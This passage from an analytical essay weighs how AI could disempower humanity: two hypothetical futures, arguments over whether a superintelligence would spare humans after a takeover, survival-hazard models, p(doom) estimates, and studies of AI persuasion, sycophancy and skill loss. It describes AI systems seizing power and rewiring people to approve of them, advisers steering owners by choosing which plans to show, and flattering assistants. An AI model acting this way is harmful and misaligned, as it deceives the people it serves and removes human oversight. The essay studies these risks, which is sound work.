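The 0.19 bound applies to evolutionary futures, which could contain flourishing humans or no humans at all, so it is not the probability of a bad future or of a degraded state. Case A is an evolutionary future, so the bound covers it. The bound may not cover Case B, because if its AI systems seized power early, the assessor has already counted that event in the 10%.

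### Whether owning capital would protect an elite

In Case A, ten million people survive all this and keep their property. Writers who agree about almost everything else in the story disagree about whether anyone could keep their property.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect companies to automate from the bottom up. In their illustration, a company in 2030 can buy an AI system that is faster and better than its junior staff and does one employee's work for $10,000 a year. The company first hires fewer graduates, then none, and later starts dismissing more senior people. Eventually, some boards find that their companies do better without even a human chief executive. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions or sceptical managers could slow this down, and that work which depends on prestige or personal contact may take longer to automate.

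The curse in their title is an analogy with countries that are rich in natural resources and neglect their citizens. On this view, once AI does the work, governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Capital and control over AI then matter far more than labour, and the existing hierarchy may become permanent because nobody can work their way up. The people who own capital at that point would keep their position and form the elite in Case A.

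Others think the owners would lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power while technology is advancing rapidly. He gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Human owners could lose control of the economy without anyone confiscating their wealth, and even while that wealth grows. If their share of the world's capital shrank by 10% a year because new AI-run firms kept and reinvested some of their earnings, it would halve in less than seven years. If the whole economy grew by 30% a year over the same period, the owners' wealth would still rise by 17% a year, since 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17.

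The aristocracy is an imperfect precedent, because the entrepreneurs who displaced it were also human. For humans as a whole to lose their share, AI systems must be able to own things, or control them so completely that ownership makes no difference. If even 0.1% of humans' share passed to AI systems each year, humans would lose about a quarter of it over three centuries. In Case A, ten million people still own everything after that long, so the law must have barred AI systems from owning property, and somebody must have enforced it.

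*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that owners keep their shares only because a state protects property, and that they have no army of their own. In its scenario, a government at war requisitions their aircraft and factories. When the owners sue, the government arrests them and takes their assets. Generals and members of Congress replace the arms company's directors, and the AI system that runs the company keeps building missiles. States that seize property today usually suffer for it, because people stop working hard if they expect to lose what they earn. AI workers would keep working, which would remove that deterrent.

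The essay applies the same reasoning to government. Human leaders need sleep and take in only a fraction of what their AI systems know. It argues that states that leave fewer decisions to people have the advantage in a conflict, so human leaders eventually become ceremonial. The essay concedes that an economy in which humans keep some productive role might do better than one that AI runs alone, and that nobody can be certain how such an economy would work. If it did do better, the argument would fail at its first step.

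The expropriation argument is most convincing for owners who get in the way. The shipping owner signs every plan, so a government that took her shares would gain whatever she spends on herself but hardly any control it didn't already have. Her compliance may protect her ownership. However, the essay exposes a gap in Case A, which describes the owners in detail but never mentions who runs the state that protects them.

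Drago and Laine's elite and Millidge's aristocrats could be the same people at different times. Ownership might fix everyone's rank in the first years, when machines are scarce and expensive, and then matter less as the economy outgrows the people who paid for it. Drago and Laine want to avoid both outcomes by spreading AI widely, aligning it with individual users and strengthening democratic institutions while people still have some leverage.

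### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios leave out any meaningful opposition. This is part of his broader charge of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair to *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the paper, the pressure to adopt AI comes from the incentives of managers, ministers and consumers, any of whom could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition limits the overall outcome even where everyone is free, for a while, to make uncompetitive choices. People can still decline to adopt AI, but competition makes them lose ground to those who adopt it, which could be called a form of determinism.

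They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily." Companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and police with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička is right that this argument is thin. A struggle over who controls the machines could decide the outcome, but the paper spends only a few paragraphs on it, giving reasons why resistance might fail without working out when it would succeed.

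His historical examples support his argument less than they first appear to. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. These episodes show that people resist, but he grants that their direct effects were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, are a better example because they won some protection, which they could do because the studios still needed writers.

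A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so workers have the most leverage before automation has gone far, when the harm is still small and wages may even be rising. Jedlička's answer to this problem is a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. People who act on a forecast don't have to wait for the damage, so a frightening enough account of disempowerment might lead them to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible and presumably hope their account will have this effect.

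He also doubts that the process would be uniform. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy closely, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Small early decisions can have long effects, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the track width for its railways. A law on whether AI systems may own property might be another such decision.

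But differences between countries protect people only if the cautious countries can survive alongside less cautious ones. That requires coordination or a strong defence, two of Assadi's three conditions, and Jedlička thinks full global standardisation is unlikely. His critique can therefore raise or lower the earlier bound. If public anger produces a treaty, the assessor might lower her estimate of the chance of no strong coordination from 60% to 40%, which would reduce the bound from 0.19 to about 0.13. If it produces hostile blocs, she might raise her estimate to 80%, which would increase the bound to 0.25.

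Jedlička does not claim to know whether a revolt would succeed. He accepts that a government might put one down and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades or settle a society's path permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to expect that people would keep control in the end.

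Case A looks too smooth, because at no point in about three centuries do many owners refuse to sign at once. A more believable version would include at least one serious attempt to take back control and the reason it failed. Case B does include the resentment that Jedlička expects, and its AI systems ended it by altering people's brains. Competition does not explain why they did this, because a firm that no longer needs workers or customers gains nothing by making them content.

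## Estimating whether humans would be kept, and how likely such futures are

Competition also doesn't explain why the AI systems in Case B keep a billion people alive. The AI systems hold all the power and need no workers or customers, and the people take up land and energy that machines could use. Unless the AI systems have a lasting reason to keep them, Case B is probably an early stage of extinction, like the comfortable months in *AI 2027*.

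### What an AI system might want humans for

One possible reason to keep humans is trade. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. So it might seem that people would always have something to sell to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

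Yudkowsky replies that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes both countries will continue to exist. Suppose a woman can earn $10 a day selling things to AI systems, but machines on the land that houses and feeds her would earn $50 a day. The AI systems would gain more by taking her land than by trading with her. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the price of their hay.

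Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and build better trading partners from the material. He thinks that so many cows survive partly because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful, and that their numbers might collapse once laboratories can grow meat.

Carl Shulman, who argued with Soares in the comments on that post, mentions science as another reason to keep people. But an AI that wanted to study humans wouldn't need a billion of them, and brain scans might work as well. People are no safer if they happen to satisfy some other drive of the AI, because something else may satisfy it better. The approving creatures at the end of *AI 2027* exist for that reason. Soares expects an AI with some liking for humans to build an improved copy of humanity, which he does not count as sparing us. He compares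 it to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. If the AI systems in Case B keep people for their approval, those people are safe only until somebody designs a source of approval that needs fewer resources.

The AI might also keep humans because someone else values them. It could expect to meet aliens who would buy them, or at least scans of them. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each keeps its side because it predicts that the other will too. For example, humans who had built a friendly AI somewhere else might devote some resources to what an unfriendly AI wants, provided that AIs of that kind spare their own humans. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brain-states to aliens, but he points out that people who ask why an AI wouldn't just leave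 us alone are not usually thinking of this.

The remaining reason an AI might keep humans is that it picked up some concern for people in training. Most of the debate has been about this reason, because very little concern might be enough.

### The price of sunlight

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth alive it would have to leave a hole for the light that now reaches us. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, and the Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of it. The share is therefore

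πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky works out the same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which comes to $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. An AI that seeks as much energy as possible and has no interest in us gets slightly less if it leaves the hole, so it won't leave one.

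In his reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same small number. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He argues that even a very weak preference for or against our survival would therefore outweigh the resources at stake.

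Both arguments are valid. An AI that cares about humans even slightly would keep them alive if doing so took few enough resources, but the amount makes no difference to an AI that doesn't care at all. Christiano and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. Christiano thinks minds acquire preferences messily and that few would be wholly indifferent to the civilisation that made them. He puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%.

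Christiano seems right that nobody knows enough about the psychology of future AI systems to be nearly certain that they would be indifferent to humans. But his argument does not show that AI systems that cared about humans would care about people as they are. They could care about something roughly human, which Soares's improved copies would satisfy.

The amount of sunlight the AI gives up also depends on how it provides for humans. If the hole could not follow the Earth, the AI would have to leave a gap around the whole orbit and give up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sunlight, nearly a hundred thousand times as much as with a moving hole. The AI could also give up much less than a hole's worth of sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. That covers only the energy bodies burn, not farms or a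 livable climate. The ten million owners in Case A would need one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

An AI that kept the Earth habitable might lose more from delay than from the sunlight it gave up. It would have to build its industry a little more slowly, and distant galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and the AI would lose well below a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. For example, if an AI's reachable resources shrank evenly to nothing over ten billion years, it would lose one part in 120 billion of them in a month.

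Greenblatt adds that an AI with only a slight motive to save humans might choose whichever method uses the fewest resources. It could destroy the oceans and forests and keep people in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which might take a trillionth of its resources or less. So the kind of regard that Christiano thinks likely could easily leave humans in a degraded state, because it would keep them alive but give the AI no reason to return any power to them.

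### When even a small price is too high

These calculations compare the Earth with the whole Sun or the reachable universe, but an economy has to grow for some time before it can use either. Until then, the comparison is with the rest of the Earth, and people use a large share of the planet's resources. Farming alone covers more than a third of the world's land.

David Duvenaud describes this stage in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. For a long time people might enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Then land or power becomes scarce. Perhaps ten or a hundred people live on an acre that could run millions of virtual beings, and the government begins to regard the residents as "criminally decadent". Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his story, and he accepts that humans might go on collecting a small income forever.

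His example is uncomfortable because the case against the humans is partly moral. An AI could care a lot about welfare and still prefer a million happy virtual beings to one family. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing crops, robots have won legal rights and can vote, and the mostly machine electorate gives little weight to the moral argument for preserving humans.

War between AI systems could give them a much stronger reason not to protect humans. A few days' delay makes almost no difference to society as a whole, but it could decide which side in a war gets most of the resources, so neither side can risk slowing down for human safety. Christiano considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. An impatient AI, which cares much more about this month than about the distant future, might also refuse to wait. Greenblatt also mentions neglect,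 because human organisations often fail to get around to tiny tasks unrelated to their main work, and keeping humans alive might be such a task for an AI. He thinks neglect is unlikely, though, since an AI running a huge industrial expansion may be better at small tasks than we are.

People might also be dangerous to the AI. Soares points out that humans who built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all. Shulman replies that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. If Shulman is right, the AI would not need to kill people to contain the threat, but the survivors would live under guard.

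Case A looks safest in its first decades, while the owners' property rights still have force and machines are not yet short of land. Case B can last only if its AI systems have stopped fighting one another and care about people in particular, as they are. The case already assumes the first condition, but an assessor has to add the second.

### A model of survival after a takeover

Even if AI systems spare people at first, something may kill them later. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat this much as an actuary treats individual deaths. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) At each time t after the takeover there is a hazard m(t), the yearly risk that humanity dies out. The probability that humanity is still alive at time t is

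M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds),

and its expected lifespan E[T] is the integral of M(t) from zero to infinity. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, humanity can expect to last 100 years after the takeover and has about a 5% chance of lasting 300.

Growiec and Prettner vary the hazard to represent different failures. If the AI doesn't care about people, M(t) is zero from the start, which is Yudkowsky's prediction. If it values only some of what people need, they may survive until a new technology lets it supply those things without the rest. For example, an AI might value food production but have no goal that involves oxygen, so people would be safe only while it couldn't produce food without oxygen. The AI might also stop working, as Forster's Machine does, and leave people with equipment they can't run.

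The most interesting version has a risk that builds up slowly. The AI means well, but growth has side effects such as pollution, new weapons or the loss of any purpose in life. Let C(t) be consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and let ε measure how strongly growth raises the risk:

m(t) = ε log C(t).

If consumption starts at subsistence and grows at a steady rate g, then log C(t) = gt. The hazard is εgt, and

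M(t) = exp(−εgt² / 2), E[T] = √(π / 2εg).

If ε = 0.001 and growth is 30% a year, a rate that Growiec and Prettner consider possible after full automation, the hazard is 0.3% a year after ten years and 3% a year after a century. Humanity's expected survival time is then 72 years, and its chance of lasting the three centuries that Case A takes to develop is less than one in 700,000. With growth of 5% a year, its expected survival time is 177 years, and its chance of lasting three centuries is about 10%.

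In this version, extinction is eventually certain, however small ε is. That follows from the assumption that the hazard keeps rising, and nobody has measured ε (0.001 is only an illustration). Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard that rises towards a ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.01% a year, humanity would have at least a 97% chance of lasting three centuries and could expect to last ten thousand years or more. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough. If it started at 1% a year and each year fell to 98% of its previous level, the yearly hazards would add up to about 0.5, and the chance of never dying out would be e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%.

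Whether the hazard falls depends on who can respond to it. Growiec and Prettner draw on earlier work in which humans stay in charge, notice the danger as they get richer and spend more on safety, so the risk rises and then declines. They expect the same from an AI that accepts corrections to its goals. An AI that fixed its goals before anyone noticed the danger might do nothing about the danger. The owners' unused right to refuse a plan in Case A could therefore matter a great deal, because it gives them a way to lower the hazard if a refusal would really change what the AI systems do.

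Growiec and Prettner conclude that a takeover by AI without guaranteed alignment would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to "mere decades". This estimate depends on their judgement of how large the hazards are, since the equations alone would allow much longer survival.

### What the probability estimates count

Growiec and Prettner also break p(doom) into parts. Let p₁ be the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. Let p₃ be the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ the probability that an AI with good initial goals can't correct them later. Then

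p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. The paper defines doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, so this figure doesn't give a separate probability that humans survive without power. It also excludes some futures in which they do. The probability of an AI takeover, after which humans can no longer interfere with the AI's decisions, is p₁p₂, or 25%. The 6% not counted as doom is a future the paper calls cornucopia, in which the AI rules well and people become fantastically rich. An assessor could count Case A as doom, because the owners have no real influence, or as cornucopia, because they are rich and content.

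The same ambiguity affects the estimates they collect. Toby Ord's figure of one in six is for existential catastrophe over the next century, which in his sense includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but they give it as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their list of individual guesses, taken from the website of the campaign group PauseAI, runs from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to over 95% for Yudkowsky. Some of these people may have meant extinction and others any terrible outcome, so we can't tell from the list how far their views differ on either.

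Surveys often deliberately combine extinction with survival in a degraded state. In a 2023 survey of thousands of machine-learning researchers, the research group AI Impacts included questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Respondents could have answered 100% whether they were sure that humans would survive as pampered dependants or sure that all humans would die.

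The forecasting site Metaculus asks a narrower question, which covers extinction and near-extinction but not degraded survival. In March 2026 its users put the probability of either happening by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI responsible for about three of those five percentage points. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because forecasters can't lose points for being wrong if everyone is dead.

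Duvenaud gave a much higher estimate, telling Wiblin in August 2025 that the probability of doom by 2100 was 70–80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are not literally dead. They might, for instance, exist as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. His figure covers both slow disempowerment and a sudden takeover, and he thinks the most likely future has some of each.

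Wiblin then asked what the figure would be if Duvenaud considered a future full of competing intelligent beings good. Duvenaud said 5–10%, mostly from the risk that some stable ruler would lock in the wrong values. His forecast of events hadn't changed, so about 65 to 70 percentage points of his p(doom) come from his judgment of which futures are good. The 70–80% is therefore not a forecast of human deaths.

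Greenblatt comes closest to giving a separate estimate for survival, although he calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that AI systems with their own goals have seized effectively all power, and considers who would die. He thinks it 85% likely that these systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 80% likely that a slight motive would be enough. This implies about a 70% chance that people survive the systems' industrial expansion for that reason. After allowing for stronger motives and for disasters that leave some people alive, he puts the chance of extinction from the expansion at 15%. He adds about four percentage points for AI systems that want to kill people, and about five for the violence of the takeover.

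In total, nobody survives in roughly 25% of takeovers. In the other 75%, some people survive but hold no power. About a third of people still die in those cases, so the expected death toll is half of everyone alive at the time.

Nearly all of this depends on the 85% chance that the AI systems would care even a little. One commenter on the notes accepted the general argument but could not put that chance above 10–15%. With 12.5% instead, Greenblatt's 70% drops to 10%. Greenblatt has also changed his mind since the earlier discussion under Soares's post, where he gave a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone.

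His 75% estimate covers neither test case well. Case A falls outside his definition of a takeover, which excludes power that AI systems gain by paying or trading with humans in deals they largely keep. Case B involves a takeover, but he counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into very different people without their consent. One of his examples is making everyone highly approving of the AI. By that rule, many of the first people in Case B count as dead, even though they went on falling in love and walking in the mountains after the AI systems altered them.

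| Estimate | Figure | What it counts | Separate figure for survival without power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No |
| Ord, 2020 | One in six over the next century | Existential catastrophe from any cause | No |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 5% by 2100, about three points of it from AI | Extinction or near-extinction | No; leaves it out |
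| Duvenaud, speaking to Wiblin | 70–80% by 2100 | Loss of almost everything he values | No |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | 25%, if AI systems take over | Extinction, counting some altered people as dead | Roughly: 75%, if AI systems take over |

Assadi's lower bound doesn't provide the missing number either, so an assessor who wants a figure for degraded survival has to split one of the combined estimates herself. Suppose she starts from the survey's 5% and assumes that all of it comes from AI takeovers of the kind Greenblatt describes. Under his split, the probability of extinction is 1.25% and the probability of survival without power is 3.75%. If she instead thinks AI systems would spare people in only one takeover in ten, the probabilities are 4.5% and 0.5%. Both splits are consistent with the survey, but degraded survival is more than seven times as likely under Greenblatt's.

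## Finding out whether people's wants come from their tools

The shipping owner doesn't clearly belong with people who survive without power, because she could refuse any plan she disliked. But that ability means little if the systems that write the plans also formed her likes and dislikes, so an assessor has to find out where her wants come from. The source is clear in Case B, where everyone knows that AI systems altered people's brains. In Case A there was no such obvious intervention, and the owner has simply spent her life among tools that obey her.

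### How an adviser can shape the person it serves

The owner can't follow everything that happens in a shipping network, so she reads her adviser's summaries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid technological change, suggests that even powerful people might have no alternative. It argues that AI could soon produce a century of progress in a decade, while people would think no faster than before. That would be like living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Superintelligent advisers would help, but people would still need time to think before they could make good decisions. The owner would fall behind other owners if she insisted on reading the original documents, but if she reads only summaries, she can't see what they leave out.

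The adviser also chooses which plans to show her. Suppose there are five plans, which she would rank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If the adviser shows her only plans 4 and 5, she picks plan 4. By showing a plan only alongside ones she likes less, the adviser can get her to choose any plan except plan 5, without lying to her or changing what she wants.

She could ask for the missing plans, but she has never drafted plans herself, and without that practice she wouldn't suspect that a better one exists. She could also dismiss her adviser, but if she keeps the advisers she enjoys and replaces the ones that irritate her, she will end up with one that pleases her, even if no adviser set out to flatter her.

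An adviser can also change the owner herself, in four ways. Suppose she used to keep an unprofitable port open for the sake of the town around it, and this year she signs a plan to close it. She may wrongly believe that everyone has left the town (a changed belief). She may have stopped caring about the town (a changed want). She may no longer be able to work out what the port costs her (a lost skill). Or she may still be able to work it out but feel unable to decide anything until the adviser has spoken (dependence).

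A fact would correct the false belief, practice might restore the skill, and time without the adviser might end the dependence. None of these would reverse a changed want. Case A relies mainly on changed wants, but researchers have mostly measured the other three effects.

### Changed beliefs

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, mostly from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

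In the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them made no clear difference.

The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, it answered almost at once, in nearly 300 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. A partner's persuasiveness depended closely on the number of claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. By stipulation, the AI systems in Case A don't lie to the owners, but this result suggests they could still shape the owners' opinions by giving them more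 true claims than they could weigh.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

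A policy rating doesn't separate beliefs from wants. Someone may come to support a new tax because she has learned what it would pay for, or because she now cares more about the people it would help. The link with the number of claims suggests that most of the change in ratings came from changed beliefs, but the experiments didn't test this.

The owner also talks to her adviser every day. Ten conversations would move her by 19 points if the leftover 1.9 points from each added up, but by only 1.9 if each conversation just renewed the last one's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a topic for future research.

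### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

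The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI that was either flattering or not. Afterwards, those who had used the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They thought the AI's answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

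This is mainly evidence that people's beliefs about their own conduct changed. A person who thinks she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, however much she values the friendship, so a lower willingness to apologise need not reflect a changed want. The "dependence" in the title means only that people said after one session that they intended to return, which is much weaker than being unable to manage without the AI.

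The experiments do clearly show why a person might end up with a flattering adviser. The participants didn't ask for flattery, but they mistook it for quality. An owner who chose the adviser whose answers seemed best to her would probably make the same mistake. Companies that train their models on users' ratings would then reinforce the flattery, and that feedback loop is also relevant to whether the degraded state would be permanent.

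### Lost skills

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, with or without the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then did three more on their own. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems. Weak solvers in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers, so the groups may have differed in ability.

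The second experiment removed this flaw by testing everyone without AI beforehand. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the problems and the group without AI solved 77%, a smaller gap than in the first experiment. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, though that difference may have been chance. Most of the gap came from the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, had similar results.

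Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget arithmetic they learned at school. More likely, the people without AI had warmed up by practising, and some of those with it had come to expect instant answers. That makes these experiments more relevant to Case A, where the owners never learned to run a shipping network, rather than learning and then forgetting.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles and varied how easy it was to get help from an AI. People asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their scores with help also overestimated what they could do alone. By the same reasoning, a shipping network that runs well with AI help is no evidence that its owner could run it without that help.

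Professionals may lose skills too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several studies, including one of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. The review's other results are mixed. One study detected no later loss of skill. In a trial in high-school mathematics, unrestricted AI help left pupils worse at working alone, but a version that guided them through the problems largely avoided this. Developers could therefore build an adviser that keeps its user competent, if the user wanted that enough to accept slower answers.

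### What people hand over in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closest to looking for changes in what people want. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

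The classifiers checked conversations for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, that the user would leave value judgements to the AI, and that the user would let the AI take actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing to a partner. The severe form of the first risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. At a hundred million conversations a day, the first rate alone would mean 76,000 conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

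Most of these conversations show only that harm was possible. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted against their own values. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, regretted it at once, and said, "It wasn't me."

The researchers found no such case for value judgements, the category closest to wants. They warn that some may still have occurred, because they could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A person whose wants had really changed would have nothing to regret, so the more complete the change, the less likely this method would be to find it.

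User ratings can't fill the gap. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when people noticed that something had gone wrong, as with the messages to partners. The shipping owner's satisfaction with her adviser is therefore very weak evidence about what the adviser has done to her.

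In the same data, users showed severe reliance on the AI in more than one conversation in 10,000, for example by saying that they couldn't get through the day without it. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell how long this lasted. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the three risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Users may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

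### Whether people will defer because AI decides better

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their independence even to advisers that served them perfectly. He makes four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward could make up for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. As it does, people will hand over more and more decisions, until it is illogical to decide for oneself and get a worse result.
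4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to resist human ones.

He points to self-driving cars. According to a study he cites, Waymo's robotaxis had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If a car is that much safer, people may have a duty to stop driving. But a car designed above all to prevent harm might refuse to take its passenger to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night.

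The experiments only partly support the third assumption. People hand over decisions, but often for reasons other than the quality of those decisions. They asked for more help with puzzles when it cost less. They preferred advisers that flattered them, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Krook allows for this when he mentions laziness and fatigue, and his examples include dating apps whose users are tired of swiping. If ease and flattery are enough, people may defer to AI long before it decides better than they do. That makes his forecast more likely, but it also means people might not get better decisions by deferring.

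His first and third assumptions also conflict. If nothing can make up for the loss of autonomy, it is logical to refuse the AI's advice even when the result is somewhat worse. Deciding for oneself is illogical only if results are all that matters. Krook calls this a catch-22, but people who agreed with his first assumption could escape it by accepting the worse results.

A person can also let a machine choose the means while still choosing the ends. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and loses that choice only if the car refuses to go there. It is clear what it means for an AI to be better at choosing routes or avoiding accidents, but less clear what it would mean for one to be better at deciding whether a shipping owner should care about a town, unless she already has some standard for judging that decision.

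Krook's main analogy is conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run the life of someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under one and told the judge that she wanted her life back. Her wants still conflicted with the arrangement, and they helped to end it. The owner in Case A has no such wants, so the analogy fits an earlier stage, when people are losing control and still mind. Much of Krook's argument rests on such comparisons, which make the handover easy to imagine but give little idea of how far it would go.

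### From ordinary users to a ruling group

Nobody in these studies resembled an owner in Case A.

| Source | Effect measured | For how long | In whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Changed beliefs, perhaps mixed with wants | Conversations of 10 to 14 minutes; follow-up after 4.5 to 10 months | Online survey participants |
| Cheng and colleagues | Changed beliefs about one's own conduct; intention to return | One session | Volunteers judging imagined or real quarrels |
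| Liu and colleagues | Skill and persistence | 10 to 15 minutes, with a test straight afterwards | Online participants in the US |
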